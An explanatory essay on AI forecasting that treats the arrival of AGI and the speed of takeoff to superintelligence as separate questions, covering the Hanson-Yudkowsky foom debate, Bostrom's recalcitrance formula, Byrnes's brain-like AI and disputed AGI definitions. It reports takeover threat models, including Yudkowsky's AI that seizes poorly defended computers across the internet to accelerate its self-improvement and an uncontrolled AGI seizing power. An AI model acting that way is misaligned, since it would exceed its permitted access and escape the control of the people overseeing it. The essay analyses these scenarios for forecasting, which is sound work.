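# Foom and the arrival of AGI as separate thresholds in AI forecasting

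## AGI, superintelligence and the time between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human professional. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all of those tasks. Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive and how long superintelligence will take to follow. "Foom" is the view that it will follow within days, weeks or a few months, because AI would by then be doing the work of improving AI. Almost any view on when AGI will arrive is compatible with almost any view on how quickly superintelligence will follow.

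An AGI in this sense could do any job that a person can do through a computer. A firm could have it draft a supply contract, find a fault in the payroll software, and then handle an unfamiliar kind of tax problem, learning the rules about as well as a capable recruit. It does not need a body, so the definition covers only the thinking involved in jobs such as plumbing and nursing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, describes a slightly higher bar called "Top human-Expert Dominating AI". Such a system must match or exceed the best professionals at tasks that include learning new skills. Given enough resources, it could automate almost all remote cognitive work. The paper's own working definition of AGI is looser and covers only most economically valuable work.

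Superintelligence is harder to picture than AGI because nobody has seen anything like it. Comparing it with institutions instead of individuals may help. If an AGI could replace one good member of a cancer laboratory, a superintelligence could give the laboratory, within weeks, results that would otherwise have taken the whole field decades. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay critical of the foom hypothesis, similarly describes the gap between the two as the step from the capability of a single human to that of human civilization.

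Neither threshold is sharp. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI capabilities may stay jagged, exceptional in some domains and poor in others. Since AGI must be able to do virtually all cognitive tasks, its arrival date depends on its weakest skills. A system could be far past human level in mathematics for years before it could manage a long project as well as a professional does. In that case, some of the progress toward superintelligence would have happened before the system qualified as the first AGI.

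Forecasts can also date a capability at different stages. Sarma and colleagues separate its first existence, probably inside the company that developed it, from its deployment in products and from its measurable effects on society. Years could pass between these stages, and the date of first existence is the one that matters for takeoff.

### The date and the interval

A timeline, in the jargon of the field, is a forecast of the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, such as AGI. Takeoff is the passage from AGI to superintelligence, and its speed is a matter of how long the passage takes. One sum connects the two:

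date of superintelligence = date of AGI + length of takeoff

A timeline forecast for AGI concerns when AGI arrives, and foom concerns the time from AGI to superintelligence. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and a takeoff of fifteen years expects superintelligence in 2045, as does someone who expects AGI early in 2045 and a takeoff of three months. They would still plan for very different worlds in 2040, when the first expects people to have lived with AGI for a decade and the second expects AGI not to exist yet.

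The date of superintelligence is the date of AGI plus the length of the takeoff, and evidence can change a forecaster's estimate of one without changing the other. If AI systems master ordinary office work sooner than expected, that is a reason to expect AGI earlier, but not by itself a reason to expect a shorter takeoff. The sum still holds if the two turn out to be linked in practice.

Adding a takeoff length to an AGI date is simple when each is a single number, but forecasters usually publish medians (the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened), and medians generally can't be added. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2 years and a 40 percent chance of arriving in 20, and gives takeoff a 60 percent chance of lasting 1 year and a 40 percent chance of lasting 15, regardless of when AGI arrives. The medians are 2 years and 1 year,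 which suggests superintelligence in 3 years. But the chance that AGI comes early and takeoff is also short is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The median is actually 17 years, the next-earliest possibility, in which AGI comes early but takeoff is long. Means can be added (9.2 years plus 6.6 years gives 15.8), but forecasters seldom report them. Adding a median AGI date from one source to a median takeoff length from another can therefore give a date that is wrong by a decade or more.

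### Foom and hard takeoff

AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, suggests that the word "foom" imitates the sound of a substance instantly expanding to a huge volume, and calls it "more or less a synonym" of "hard takeoff". The forum LessWrong, in its entry on the subject, defines a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades. A takeoff could be soft because the learning algorithm needs more than the hardware can deliver, or because the AI needs feedback from the physical world, which arrives only in real time.

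In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. In "AI Go Foom", a post from that November, Hanson tried to state Yudkowsky's case before answering it. His version ended with a single computer going in a few days from less than human intelligence to being smart enough to take over the world. In that scenario AGI and superintelligence arrive at practically the same time, because the computer crosses both thresholds within days.

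Yudkowsky cared less about how long a foom would take in calendar time, and wrote that one lasting two years would still carry the weight of his argument. He counted in sequential computing steps. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 operations one after another in a week, about 10^17 in two years and about 10^19 in a century, and he regarded that whole range as a narrow window. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his range as a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point, and excludes decades. The starting point matters because a takeoff measured from AI's first noticeable contribution to AI research will be much longer than one measured from AGI, even if the events are identical. The end point can vary too. LessWrong's definition of takeoff ends with an AI "capable enough to control the fate of civilization", which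 is a test of power as much as of skill.

The more common and narrower meaning of foom is a takeoff that lasts days to months and is fast because AI improves AI. Yudkowsky's two-year case does not fit this definition.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three classes: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades to centuries). These are best read as rough bands, since a takeoff of three weeks fits none of them. Usage has since changed. A six-month takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but it is hard on LessWrong's, and most forecasters today would call it fast. Sarma and colleagues would call it rapid, a term they use for years of progress compressed into months or weeks, which covers both Bostrom's fast and moderate classes. The newer usage makes practical sense if the classes are meant to show whether people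 could see the change in time to respond, because a legislature that needs two years to pass a law can do little more with six months than with six days.

Foom is often discussed together with recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. Most accounts of foom attribute its speed to this loop, but the loop can also run slowly if each round takes a long time or yields little improvement.

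A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above the previous trend, whereas speed is how much time a change takes. Progress can be fast without being discontinuous, as when a quantity steadily doubles every month, and a sudden jump can be followed by years of little change.

People combine these ideas in unexpected ways. AISafety.info reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks there will very likely be an intelligence explosion, a runaway self-improvement loop that would compress years of AI progress into months or less. Yet he predicts what he calls a slow takeoff, meaning a continuous one that eventually becomes very fast. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by human researchers may produce very large leaps before any self-improvement loop begins. If he is right, a hard takeoff could happen without the self-improvement loop usually associated with it.

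### Four combinations of date and speed

Foom can follow even if AGI arrives late. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites an expert consensus that a thinking machine was still at least several decades away, yet finds it plausible that AI systems could become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. The article finds no good lower bound on how long that rise would take, but it doesn't predict a quick one. The consensus it cites dates from the mid-2010s, and forecasts of AGI have changed a lot since then, but this doesn't affect the argument about speed, which doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

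Even if AGI arrives early, foom need not follow. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" position, which is compatible with early AGI but holds that a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research and development from superintelligent AI. Its proponents expect algorithmic progress to run into diminishing returns, or think that progress is limited by hardware, data or theoretical insight, which AI could not easily speed up. Critics reply that very capable systems would find ways around such obstacles.

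In the table below, "soon" means before 2035 and "late" means 2035 or after. "Fast" means under a year, and "slow" means several years or more.

| AGI | Takeoff | What the world looks like | Who expects or describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | Fast | AGI and superintelligence arrive within a year of each other, with few laws or safeguards ready for either | The "scaling maximalists" of Sarma and colleagues |
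| Soon | Slow | AI professionals work beside people for years, and no system far outclasses the best experts at everything | The "persistent bottleneck" position, where its holders also expect an early AGI |
| Late | Fast | A long wait for AGI, then both thresholds within a year | *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, as a plausible case |
| Late | Slow | Both thresholds come with years of warning | The less sceptical "paradigm shift advocates" of Sarma and colleagues |

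Sarma and colleagues name two idealised positions, which real forecasters mix. Scaling maximalists expect present AI designs to yield AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s, given more computing power and some help from AI in the research. They also expect AI-driven research to shorten the takeoff. Paradigm shift advocates think that deep learning, the method behind current systems, needs significant new ideas before it can yield AGI. The less sceptical among them expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, followed by a gradual takeoff.

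*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates AI research, is the fullest statement of the first position. Sarma and colleagues say that even this scenario may be consistent with gradual takeoff, because reaching AGI soon does not imply a discontinuous path afterwards. They must be using "gradual" to mean "without a jump", since a scenario of rapid gains from automated research belongs in the top row when measured by elapsed time.

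Hanson fits the bottom row only loosely. AISafety.info describes the process he expects as more gradual and spread out than Yudkowsky's, though both expect very fast change eventually. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later. This suggests that he expects time to spare, but it is weaker evidence than a dated forecast.

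The two middle rows differ in when people have time to prepare. If AGI arrives late and takeoff is fast, they have decades beforehand but almost no chance to study AGI itself. They start unprepared if AGI arrives early, but a slow takeoff then gives them years to watch real systems and correct mistakes.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives two reasons to care about the speed of takeoff. Recursive self-improvement would make the jump in capability between model releases larger, so society would lose its chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. It would also widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind. As an illustration, a company that releases a model every four months would release about thirty during a ten-year takeoff and at most one during a three-month takeoff. A rival three months behind the leader would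 trail by a fortieth of the ten-year takeoff, but in the three-month takeoff it would reach AGI only when the leader reached superintelligence.

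## The arguments that AGI would lead at once to foom

The idea that thinking machines would soon leave people far behind goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and had no doubt that it would leave human intelligence far behind.

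Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent. Anything that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity far surpasses them at designing machines, so the first step follows from the definition. Accepting that step doesn't commit a reader to any view about AGI, which only has to match a human professional. Thousands of professionals worked for decades to bring AI to its present level. Good's definition also doesn't specify how long the machine would take to design a better successor, which might be a week or twenty years.

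The philosopher David Chalmers, restating the argument, describes a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent generation. But even an endless chain of improvements could still produce a limited total gain. If each generation added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that if people can build machines equivalent to humans, there is "little doubt" that they can build more intelligent ones "shortly thereafter". He compared the change to the step from animals to people. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can try things out in their heads, and he expected minds greater than ours to speed things up again. This is a reason to expect fast progress once such minds exist, but it doesn't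 explain why they should come shortly after human-level ones.

### Yudkowsky's case for foom

Yudkowsky tried to fill that gap in blog posts he exchanged with Hanson in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes his summary, in which the increase in capability is both fast and "local", meaning that it happens inside one AI or project while the rest of the world stays much the same.

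Yudkowsky used compound interest as an analogy. Someone who holds a bond and spends the interest collects the same amount every year, so total earnings follow a straight line, y = mt. If they buy more bonds with the interest instead, earnings grow exponentially, dy/dt = my. He thought human research had progressed roughly exponentially even though human brains had hardly changed. An AI that rewrote its own way of thinking would improve the researcher as well as the stock of knowledge. He expected that process either to stop quickly, because each improvement failed to yield the next, or to accelerate explosively. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

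Yudkowsky argued that foom would require an AI to understand the theory of AI as human researchers do, and to be able to rewrite the standard textbook as well as its own code. He guessed that an AI would gain this ability at about the time it approached human level in general, though he called the guess untrustworthy. This guess is the reason for placing foom near the arrival of AGI. If skill at AI research came well before the other human skills, self-improvement would begin before AGI. If it came last, AGI would not arrive until then either, because AGI covers virtually all cognitive work.

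An AI could also speed up suddenly by acquiring spare hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great many, and has 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would apply to all the new machines. He compared this with a pile of uranium, in which the same reactions occur at any size but sustain themselves only above a certain size.

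The example depends on an AI that starts small. A system that already fills the largest data centres has no hardware 10,000 times larger to move to. It could still gain capacity by finding more efficient algorithms, since cutting the computation per task by nine tenths has much the same effect as buying ten times the hardware. But finding them takes research, and the hardware argument was attractive because it required very little of it.

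Yudkowsky's biological argument compared humans with chimpanzees. The two species share about 95 percent of their DNA and have brains with similar gross anatomy, though a large human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. Yet only humans build computers. He took this as light evidence that a few last changes can turn a mediocre mind into an extremely powerful one. He also gave two reasons to doubt it: the two lineages had time for a good deal of complex adaptation after they split, and AI built by programmers may not develop as brains did under natural selection.

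In 2013 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Its central question is how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve its own thinking. In announcing the report, he offered a more careful reading of the fossil record. A bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, so natural selection favours one only if the benefits of the extra tissue outweigh these drawbacks. Because hominid brains kept growing, he inferred that extra brain tissue had become more valuable to survival, presumably because better wiring made better use of it. He warned against inferring a direct conversion rate between brain size and intelligence. On this reading, returns did not fall off on the way to human level, but foom depends on how they behave beyond it, which is a separate question.

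### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people make other tools, and occasionally a set of them improves together in a burst. UberTool plans to start such a burst in private, keep the main improvements to itself, and then dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three such bursts in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

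Hanson thought the nearest thing to a real UberTool was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 he could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having displaced anyone. In the posts that he and Yudkowsky later collected, Hanson explains this by arguing that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

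Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output became an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson didn't see why AIs should have a greater advantage of this kind than a team of people with good tools. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on Engelbart, because improving an AI researcher changes the thing doing the research, while improving a text editor doesn't change the programmer's brain. Hanson's point about small insights still holds, because an AI improving itself would also need thousands of them, and would have to find them alone if its makers kept it secret.

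Hanson also argued that the best competitor pulls further ahead of the rest when a design depends on a few crucial choices, and less far when information leaks, competitors share standards, and they need to buy inputs from one another. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every rival form on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. He also told AI Impacts that even the intelligence of insects lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated environments. If human intelligence is also a collection of many small skills, one project is unlikely to make a discovery that puts it far ahead of everyone else.

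Hanson thought the study of economies was the best guide to how the broad capability of a whole system grows. A later post of his, *Foom Debate, Again*, recommends building categories from the many models and cases of economic growth before judging a new scenario such as foom. An economy improves through millions of separate contributions that its members trade and copy. Yudkowsky replied to such comparisons by saying that no economy has ever been able to redesign its workers' brains.

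Hanson rejected a specific scenario. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in the architecture of its AI, and the system races ahead. The system can soon take over the world, as in Hanson's 2008 summary of Yudkowsky's case, though elsewhere he allowed it weeks instead of a few days.

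He did expect very fast change. He saw human history as a series of growth modes, each with a shorter doubling time than the last, and thought that smarter machines might raise growth rates greatly. *Emulations Go Foom* describes his favoured scenario, in which firms could duplicate computer copies of human brains and put them to work. An economy that doubled every month would be an upheaval for everyone in it, whether or not any single project controlled it. So the two men disagreed mainly about how local and sudden the change would be.

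### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a way to put both sides' claims into one expression:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort each further gain in intelligence requires. Yudkowsky's bond argument concerns optimization power, the numerator of the fraction, which grows as the AI does more of the work. Hanson's argument about thousands of small insights concerns recalcitrance, the denominator.

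Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which most of the improvement comes from the system's own work. Before the crossover, people supply most of the effort, and a rise in the AI's ability adds little to the total. After it, a rise in the AI's ability noticeably increases the total effort, which raises its ability further.

A small example shows how much depends on recalcitrance after the crossover. The AI's level is 1 at the crossover. For simplicity, the example assumes that the AI does all the work from then on, so optimization power always equals its level. Recalcitrance also starts at 1, in units chosen so that the AI would double its level in a year if it kept its initial pace. The table shows how many years the AI takes to reach each level.

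| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Level 2 | Level 10 | Level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion as the level rises | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Stays constant | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Rises in proportion to the level | 1 | 9 | 99 |

With constant recalcitrance, every doubling takes about eight months. When recalcitrance rises in proportion to the level, it cancels the extra effort, so the level rises at a constant rate and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In the top row, the equation reaches infinity after one year, but in reality some limit left out of the equation would have stopped this growth by then.

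The year was an arbitrary choice of unit. In *Why AI may not foom*, a post that uses a similar equation, the constant determines whether the AI's intelligence doubles in minutes or in years. The AI with constant recalcitrance reaches level 100 in less than five days if the unit is a day, but takes 46 years if the unit is a decade, even though it is improving itself the whole time.

The same arithmetic weakens Yudkowsky's claim that a gentle takeoff needs exactly the right diminishing returns. Only constant recalcitrance gives steady exponential growth, but small departures from it make little difference over a hundredfold gain. The AI reaches level 100 in 5.8 years if recalcitrance rises as the tenth root of the level, and in 3.7 years if it falls as the tenth root. Neither is very different from the 4.6 years in the table. The two curves eventually diverge, but by then the AI may be far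 past the threshold in question.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives reasons on both sides about which row is nearest the truth. In many industries costs fall as firms gain experience, which suggests falling recalcitrance, although some of the gain comes from progress elsewhere in the economy. But people who optimise a system usually gain less from each further effort, and more intelligence may require more complexity. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* pointed out that a program already running at 25 percent of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. Yudkowsky accepted that physics sets limits, but expected them to lie very far above the human brain. Estimates of the returns to AI research are more direct evidence than any of these analogies.

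The crossover is also a different event from the arrival of AGI. One AGI as good as one researcher would add very little to a company that employs a thousand, but ten thousand cheap copies of it might take the company past the crossover almost at once. The crossover could also come before AGI, if an AI were excellent at AI research but very bad at other work, such as contract law. The closer together the two events happen, the stronger the case for treating AGI as the start of a foom.

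### Byrnes and the brain-like route

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a foom that needs no self-improvement. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become AGI. He counts a system as AGI only if it could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help. He believes that AGI will come from another kind of learning algorithm, with a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

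His evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he regards the whole as more or less one learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome. With that one brain design, people invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. An AI with an equally general algorithm would learn each new job itself, without needing engineers or other AIs to adapt it.

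Byrnes guesses that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research, compared with millions in the *AI 2027* scenario, by his reading. He expects the gap to last two years at most. At the low end, a single training run would take the system past both points within the same week. He thinks a gaming graphics card might be enough for the training, though he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish a run in a couple of weeks.

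In Bostrom's terms, people who expect LLMs to foom usually assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that automated research makes optimization power rise even faster. Byrnes assumes that recalcitrance is low, so ordinary human effort is enough for foom, and self-improvement would only speed up the last part of the rise in capability. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it is also excellent at most other things, so the disputed rise has already happened.

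He counts his two years from the first impressive result, which comes before AGI, so they have to include both the arrival of AGI and the whole takeoff. Separately, in 2025 he put the new kind of AI "probably 5 to 25 years" away, so he thinks AGI may be distant but expects a very short takeoff.

Byrnes expects most of the work to come before the first impressive result. He argues that LLMs get almost all their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. The future AI he describes would have to develop human-level understanding from scratch, and an algorithm that could do so should be able to go further with more training and little extra research. The limit on LLMs is less firm than this suggests, since developers also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, where the models may go beyond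 what people have written.

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research gave several reasons to expect a slower transition. Researchers will have a poor version of the new algorithm before they have a good one. They may combine it with LLMs or also have it imitate human text, which would make it useful earlier and at a lower level of capability. They will probably first make it work on a very large cluster of computers. He expects that someone will use such early versions to automate big chunks of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Greenblatt also argued that a simple core algorithm may still take a lot of work to develop, since much of what makes modern LLMs succeed would fit in a thirty-page guide but took many years to find.

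Byrnes had compared his future AI with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess by playing against itself and needed little extra work to go from good to superhuman. Greenblatt estimated that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play at Go took 30 to 300 times as much computation. That improvement is about 5.5 standard deviations of human skill, where one standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average player and one who beats five in six others. LLMs seem to improve more slowly as computation increases. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates, with wide error bars, that they gain about one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute (training computation multiplied by software efficiency). At that rate, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 300,000 times as much effective compute.

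Byrnes can answer that a new kind of AI needn't follow the curves of the old one, and Greenblatt partly agrees. He can imagine gains of four to six standard deviations per tenfold increase, which would carry AI through the human range in months or perhaps weeks. He thinks the full "brain in a box" story is very unlikely, at about 3 percent. In that story, a small team with fewer than about 32 top-end chips goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He counts the enormous investment in AI as modest evidence against the story, since people who expected gradual progress had predicted that investment.

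Another commenter used the evidence from biology to argue the opposite. Evolution works by small steps that must each be useful when they appear, so the brain's algorithm probably combines perhaps twenty separate innovations. Researchers might find a few of them, get an expensive or mediocre AGI, and then spend years on the rest. Byrnes replied that an AI lacking essential parts wouldn't do anything impressive. He may be right, since people copying a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until they fit the last piece. But he has not shown that brains are like that, and his figure of 30 person-years depends on it.

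### What has to hold between AGI and foom

A foom that begins at AGI and runs on self-improvement requires all of the following.

- AI at least matches its makers at AI research. An AGI can by definition do the work of a professional researcher, but matching a whole research community also takes enough copies at a bearable cost. If AGI is too expensive to run in large numbers, or is weak in the few skills that matter most at the frontier, people will go on supplying most of the effort. Capability would then grow after AGI at something like its earlier pace.
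- Returns to research do not fall too fast. If they do, AI takes over the research and produces a burst of progress, but each further gain takes longer than the last. Superintelligence might follow years later, or the improvements might run out before reaching it.
- Progress does not have to wait long for hardware or experiments. If it does, takeoff goes at the speed of chip factories and training runs, however quickly the AI thinks. Suppose that half the time in a research project goes on waiting for results. Even an AI that did all the thinking instantly could then only double the pace.

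Byrnes's argument doesn't require AIs to do the research, because he thinks a few people could make the remaining improvements themselves. He still has to assume that those improvements are easy and that the training runs are short.

These arguments leave open who would be in control at the end. For one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world, as in Yudkowsky's version, it must also keep its discoveries from leaking and do without most of what others could sell it. If Hanson is right that a project can't do this, superintelligence could still follow AGI within months, but many firms would reach it at about the same time.

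## Why the two thresholds are conflated

In the usual argument for foom, takeoff starts at or near AGI. Testing that argument requires some agreement on which system was the first AGI and when the takeoff ended. Forecasters agree on neither, so two people can expect the same machines in the same years and still report takeoffs of very different lengths.

### What people call AGI

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

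Brockman defines AGI loosely. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, given just before the release, he called it "almost this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had at first expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't turned out that way. He cares whether a system behaves as one would expect of "a real AI", which can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. A very good assistant could pass that test and still do worse than a professional at many kinds of work, so someone could accept Brockman's claim and still think that AI able to do virtually all cognitive tasks is years away.

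Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in the same month that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed, and even a single test was hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into unfamiliar environments, where it has to work out the goals and rules without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

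*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (George Musser, 2026) quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Those models were barely articulate, but they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, and for him that is what "general" means. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. Agüera y Arcas also says that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who pioneered the term, says today's machines don't yet qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading.

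Definitions of AGI also differ on whether a single system has to do everything. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) counts a collection of AI systems as AGI if together they can do virtually all cognitive tasks. The AGI Society considers each system separately. Around the time of Brockman's claim, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had helped check it. Under Davidson's definition, both models' abilities count toward AGI, but they don't show that Astra alone is AGI.

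The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that the differences between definitions of AGI used to be harmless. If AI had climbed steadily from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. Because its capabilities are uneven, a system can meet one definition years before the next. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" that was useful to point at from a distance but is much less useful now that the best systems are inside it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether humans themselves are general and describes AGI as a flawed concept even in its most coherent form.

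The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has described how this affects estimates of takeoff. In January 2026, she used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to answer the writer Dean Ball, who had claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra wrote that the model still couldn't do several useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit, but that she didn't much want to argue over a word that "practically begs to be watered down".

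In a follow-up, *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra added that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a mild version of it. Using the term this way exaggerates how long they think takeoff will be. Suppose three people all expect AI to match professionals at virtually everything in 2031 and to become superintelligent in 2032. The first calls the 2031 system AGI and reports a takeoff of one year. The second agrees with Brockman about Astra and reports more than five years. The third uses "AGI" for what the others call superintelligence, so has no takeoff to forecast. This person takes news that AGI is near to mean that superintelligence is near, and never considers foom as a separate question.

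### Where takeoff begins and ends

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines takeoff as the transition from the first roughly human-level system to one whose intelligence vastly exceeds that of present-day humanity combined. That end point is higher than the usual threshold for superintelligence, which only requires a machine to surpass the best individual people.

Davidson mostly measures an earlier period. His takeoff lasts from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks until it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by the total amount people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could make the necessary changes within a year and profit from doing so. There must also be enough computing power to run AIs in place of all the workers who do those tasks.

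Davidson's takeoff ends with AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks, which is his definition of AGI and about the point where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that this takeoff will last about three years, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. Anyone who compares those three years with Bostrom's fast, moderate and slow takeoffs is comparing the period before AGI with the period after it.

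A forecast of takeoff speed can change depending on which tasks it counts. Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, gives about a 25 percent chance that AI will go from performing 20 percent to 100 percent of the whole economy's cognitive tasks in under a year. For AI research and development tasks alone, the chance is about 10 percent. The estimates differ because Davidson expects AI to automate its own field first. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research, which would have sped up progress.

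Christiano's 2018 definition of takeoff speed is based on economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the recent rate. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be faster than any growth the world economy has had so far.

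Davidson turned this into a more general measure, the ratio between one doubling time and the next. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In his historical figures, the ratios were between 2 and 3 for the doublings from 1100 to 1913, and below 2 after that. His best guess is that AI will bring a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 before the ratios settle slightly below 2.

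Economic output reflects the effects of AI, which may come well before or well after changes in what AI can do. Davidson separates capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI systems approach and pass human intelligence, from impact takeoff, the speed at which they change the world. Regulation or safety concerns might keep very capable systems out of most workplaces, and if those barriers came down over several decades, a fast capabilities takeoff would produce a slow impact takeoff. A slow capabilities takeoff could also lead to a fast impact takeoff, if regulation held back nearly all of AI's economic effects until an uncontrolled AGI seized power. Physical equipment also limits output. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if equipment and technology stayed fixed.

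Yudkowsky thinks the economy may give no sign at all. In his main scenario, growth stays at 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds, so a measure based on output would show nothing unusual beforehand. He was rejecting Christiano's description of the fast scenario, in which growth goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30.

Others have proposed measures that avoid the terms "human-level" and "superintelligence". Tobias Baumann would measure how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world's economic activity rises. He thinks this is better than waiting for a single moment when AI surpasses people in everything, because it will probably surpass them in some fields long before others. This is still a measure of impact, so it would not capture a laboratory's best system if the laboratory kept that system to itself.

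### One history, several takeoffs

Imagine that AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks at the start of 2028. AGI arrives at the start of 2031, with enough chips to run it everywhere, and superintelligence that meets even Bostrom's standard arrives a year later. World output, which had last taken about 24 years to double, doubles between the start of 2029 and the start of 2033, then again by the start of 2034, with steady growth within each period.

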